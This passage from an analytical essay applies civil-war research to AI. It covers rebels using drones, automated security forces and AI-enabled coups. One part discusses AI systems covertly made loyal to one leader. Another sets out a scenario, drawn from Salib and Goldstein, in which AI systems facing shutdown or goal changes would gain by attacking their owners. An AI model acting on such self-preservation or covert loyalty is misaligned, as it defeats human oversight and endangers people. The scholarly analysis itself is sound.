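The grievance account centres on resentment of foreign rule, and people might come to see a few technology companies, or the machines, as foreign rulers. The columnist Adrian Wooldridge expects AI to become "the greatest grievance-producing machine the world has seen" unless governments handle the change well. Lost status could add to the danger, because professionals who have done well for decades could lose their standing quickly and at the same time, and they would know which companies had profited.

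The history Wooldridge cites is evidence against expecting civil war, though. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, had better cause to rebel than most people threatened by AI today. Few of them could vote, Parliament had banned unions, and in 1812 it made machine-breaking punishable by death. The government sent thousands of troops against them. But clashes probably killed fewer than 25 people in any one year, so the best-known revolt against new technology would not appear on a list of civil wars.

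Opponents of AI can also leave their group more easily than members of an ethnic group can. A Kurd in Turkey cannot stop being Kurdish when the government excludes Kurds, but a critic of AI can change employer, buy shares in an AI company or come to like the product. This makes the critics' shared interests less stable and gives governments many ways to divide them. Americans who distrust AI also vote, sit in Congress and run states, and most of them belong to groups that the EPR scale counts as included. The finding compares groups that have ministers with groups that don't, so it doesn't cover a conflict in which both sides have them.

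The analogy therefore gives a reason to expect anger, and some violence by individuals, where people feel ignored, but little reason to expect civil war over AI policy in a rich country.

### Revolt while it is still feasible

AI's larger effect on civil war may be to change who can win. The groups most affected would be those already in the Ethnic Power Relations (EPR) dataset, such as ethnic minorities in poor countries whose governments buy AI for policing and war.

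Rebels could be the first to gain from AI. Kempkey and colleagues describe how armed groups learn from other people's wars. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. The skills that have spread so far are human ones, such as flying drones and evading countermeasures, and involve little AI. Kempkey and colleagues think it likely that AI will also help small groups plan attacks. They are least confident that it will help separate groups coordinate, which a rebellion needs more than help with planning attacks.

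In the longer run, AI could make governments harder to overthrow. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that every ruler has depended on human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow him. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power the same day. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance would make it easier to stop unrest before it spreads.

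Paine's trade-off between rebellions and coups shows why the years in between could be the most dangerous. Suppose, as before, that control of the state is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. A rival group would have a 70 per cent chance of winning from inside the government, while AI surveillance gradually lowers its chance of winning from outside.

| Group's chance of winning from outside | Ruler's payoff from excluding | Ruler's payoff from sharing | Result |
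|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 40 | Power sharing |
| 30% | 60 | 40 | Exclusion and war |
| 5% | 100 | 40 | Exclusion without war |

At first the group is too dangerous to exclude. Once surveillance has halved its chances of winning a war, the ruler prefers to expel it and fight. Exclusion becomes safe only when the group's chances are close to zero. War would therefore become more common before it became rare. The example assumes that AI weakens groups outside the government without weakening those inside it. If the ruler alone controlled the automated forces, a minister could not use them in a coup, and the ruler could hand out ministries at no risk, but they would carry little real power.

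The same technology could help insiders seize the state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could do their work instead. They worry about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, loyalties that a developer has secretly built into a system, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power.

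Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving several independent parties access to the strongest AI capabilities. This is a form of power sharing, and it has the weakness Paine identified, since whoever receives a share also gains the means to take the rest. The arrangement should be safer if each party's access lets it detect and block misuse by the others but isn't enough to seize power alone.

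People who expect AI to weaken them have a reason to act early, as the slaveholding states did when they seceded before Lincoln took office. But this applies only to people with a real chance of winning now. A popular movement with a 5 per cent chance of taking a state worth 100 would expect to gain 5 by fighting. If fighting also meant losses of 10, the movement would do better not to fight today, even if it expected to have no chance at all tomorrow. Army officers and senior officials are different because automation would replace them and they could mount a coup while their soldiers and staff still matter. If Heath's displaced elites are dangerous, it is for the same reason.

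### When rebellion is no longer possible

If machines did most of the work and made up most of the security forces, excluded people might have no means of revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think such a state could predict and stop any challenge long before it became serious, and would have less need to satisfy its citizens. Civil wars would then be rare however unfairly rulers behaved, so the number of onsets would no longer be evidence of how exclusion affects people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume continuous progress in AI, which a war, an election or a shortage of chips could interrupt.

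### Groups whose values may get no share

Whoever controls advanced AI may decide how people use the wealth of later centuries. A small faith, a nation without AI companies, or people who care above all about animals could find that nobody spends any of it on what they value. This loss would come in the future, like the exclusion that the Bosnian Serbs expected and acted on. But the Bosnian Serbs could see an election result and a date for independence. No group has yet learned from a comparable event that nothing will be spent on what it values, so most of the conditions in the table do not hold for these groups.

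If such an event came, greater wealth would make a settlement easier to reach. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, a group that received 0.1 per cent of it would have as much as the whole world has today. That would satisfy people who want to live by their own rules in their own place, but not those who want their values to govern everyone or who always want more. Suppose a group has a 20 per cent chance of winning control of everything, and fighting would cost it 10 per cent of the total. Its expected gain from war is 10 per cent, so people who want as much as possible would reject an offer of 1 per cent, while people who only need enough for a good life would accept it rather than face an 80 per cent chance of losing.

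MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger over time. A group that waits to make its claim may then have little to bargain with. They treat this mainly as a danger of concentrated wealth, but it also gives groups likely to fall behind a reason to press for a settlement while others still need their cooperation.

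### AI systems as an excluded party

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the possibility that companies will build AI systems with human-level abilities and goals that people do not share. These systems would compete with humans, as human groups with conflicting goals compete with each other, and the competition could turn violent. Under current law an AI system owns nothing and cannot sue, so a system that expected its owners to shut it down or change its goals would gain nothing by cooperating with them.

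Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for damages, as corporations already can. They do not propose giving AI systems the vote for this purpose. The rights would allow many small trades, each too small to be worth cheating on. Suppose trade is worth 2 a year to an AI system, and a surprise attack would bring it a one-time gain of 10 but end the trade. After five years, trade would have been worth more than the attack, and the difference would keep growing. They compare this with the way trade promotes peace between countries.

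The argument depends on both sides continuing to need each other. If AI systems later learned to do everything that people do for them, trade would be worth less and an attack might be more likely to succeed. Goldstein's own analysis of commitment problems shows why neither side could be sure the other would stay peaceful after such a shift. Two of his other suggestions resemble arrangements in EPR. Giving AI systems some political and legal rights within human states is close to inclusion, and giving them a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, is close to regional autonomy.

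The EPR results cannot show whether any of this would work. No AI system has an organisation that claims to represent it in national politics, as EPR requires, and nobody knows whether these systems can feel wronged. If they have no equivalent of resentment, the theory that grievance leads to rebellion would not apply to them. The opportunity view would apply more easily, since it depends only on whether a party could fight and gain by it.

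### A share of the wealth without a say

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems a share of resources but no political power, and some proposals would treat people in much the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, suggests a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates. If such payments were enough to prevent conflict, governments could avoid it while leaving control of AI with a few companies.

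The EPR results seem to offer some support, since groups with regional autonomy rebelled about as rarely as junior partners in government. But autonomy includes political power, because a group with its own province can run the schools, choose the officials and often raise taxes. A yearly payment from the capital provides none of these powers. Oil revenue is a closer comparison, and a larger share of it did not prevent violence in the Niger Delta.

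*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, makes the main argument against relying on payments. It compares a state funded by AI revenue with states funded by oil, whose governments have less reason to look after people whose taxes they do not need. The paper takes the comparison too far by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both governments spend heavily on their people. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison more carefully, emphasising that oil money lets a state buy the loyalty of elites and the army and depend less on everyone else.

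Rulers may share wealth without sharing power, and Saudi Arabia suggests they are likely to do so when they fear unrest. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion for housing, wages and jobs. If automated police removed the fear of unrest, the same government could stop paying.

Wucherpfennig's model of power sharing leads to the same conclusion. A guaranteed share can prevent a war while the group is strong. Once the group's chance of winning falls so low that it expects to lose more than it gains by fighting, it will stay peaceful even if its share is zero. A share can therefore keep the peace in place of a say during the transition, but nothing in the model protects the share after that.

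Voting gives people some protection against cuts to their payments. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by about half, to $1,022. Two years later voters chose a successor who had promised to restore it in full. The legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula required since then, but the vote made cutting the dividend politically risky. People who received payments but could not vote would lack this means of resisting cuts.

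Winning a share in the first place may also be hard. Heath notes that elites have usually been able to block taxes on their own wealth. He adds that subsidies for displaced professionals could encourage more people to compete for elite positions and make control of the state worth fighting for. Schemes in which the government hands out the money face this problem, since each group would want to run the government.

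Direct ownership might avoid part of that problem. If citizens held shares in AI companies or in the computers that run the models, a government would have to confiscate them openly, and many of its own supporters would lose property too. The government could shrink a yearly payment much more quietly, by changing a formula or letting inflation reduce its value. But owners depend on courts and officials to enforce their claims, so they would still need some say in who the judges and officials are.
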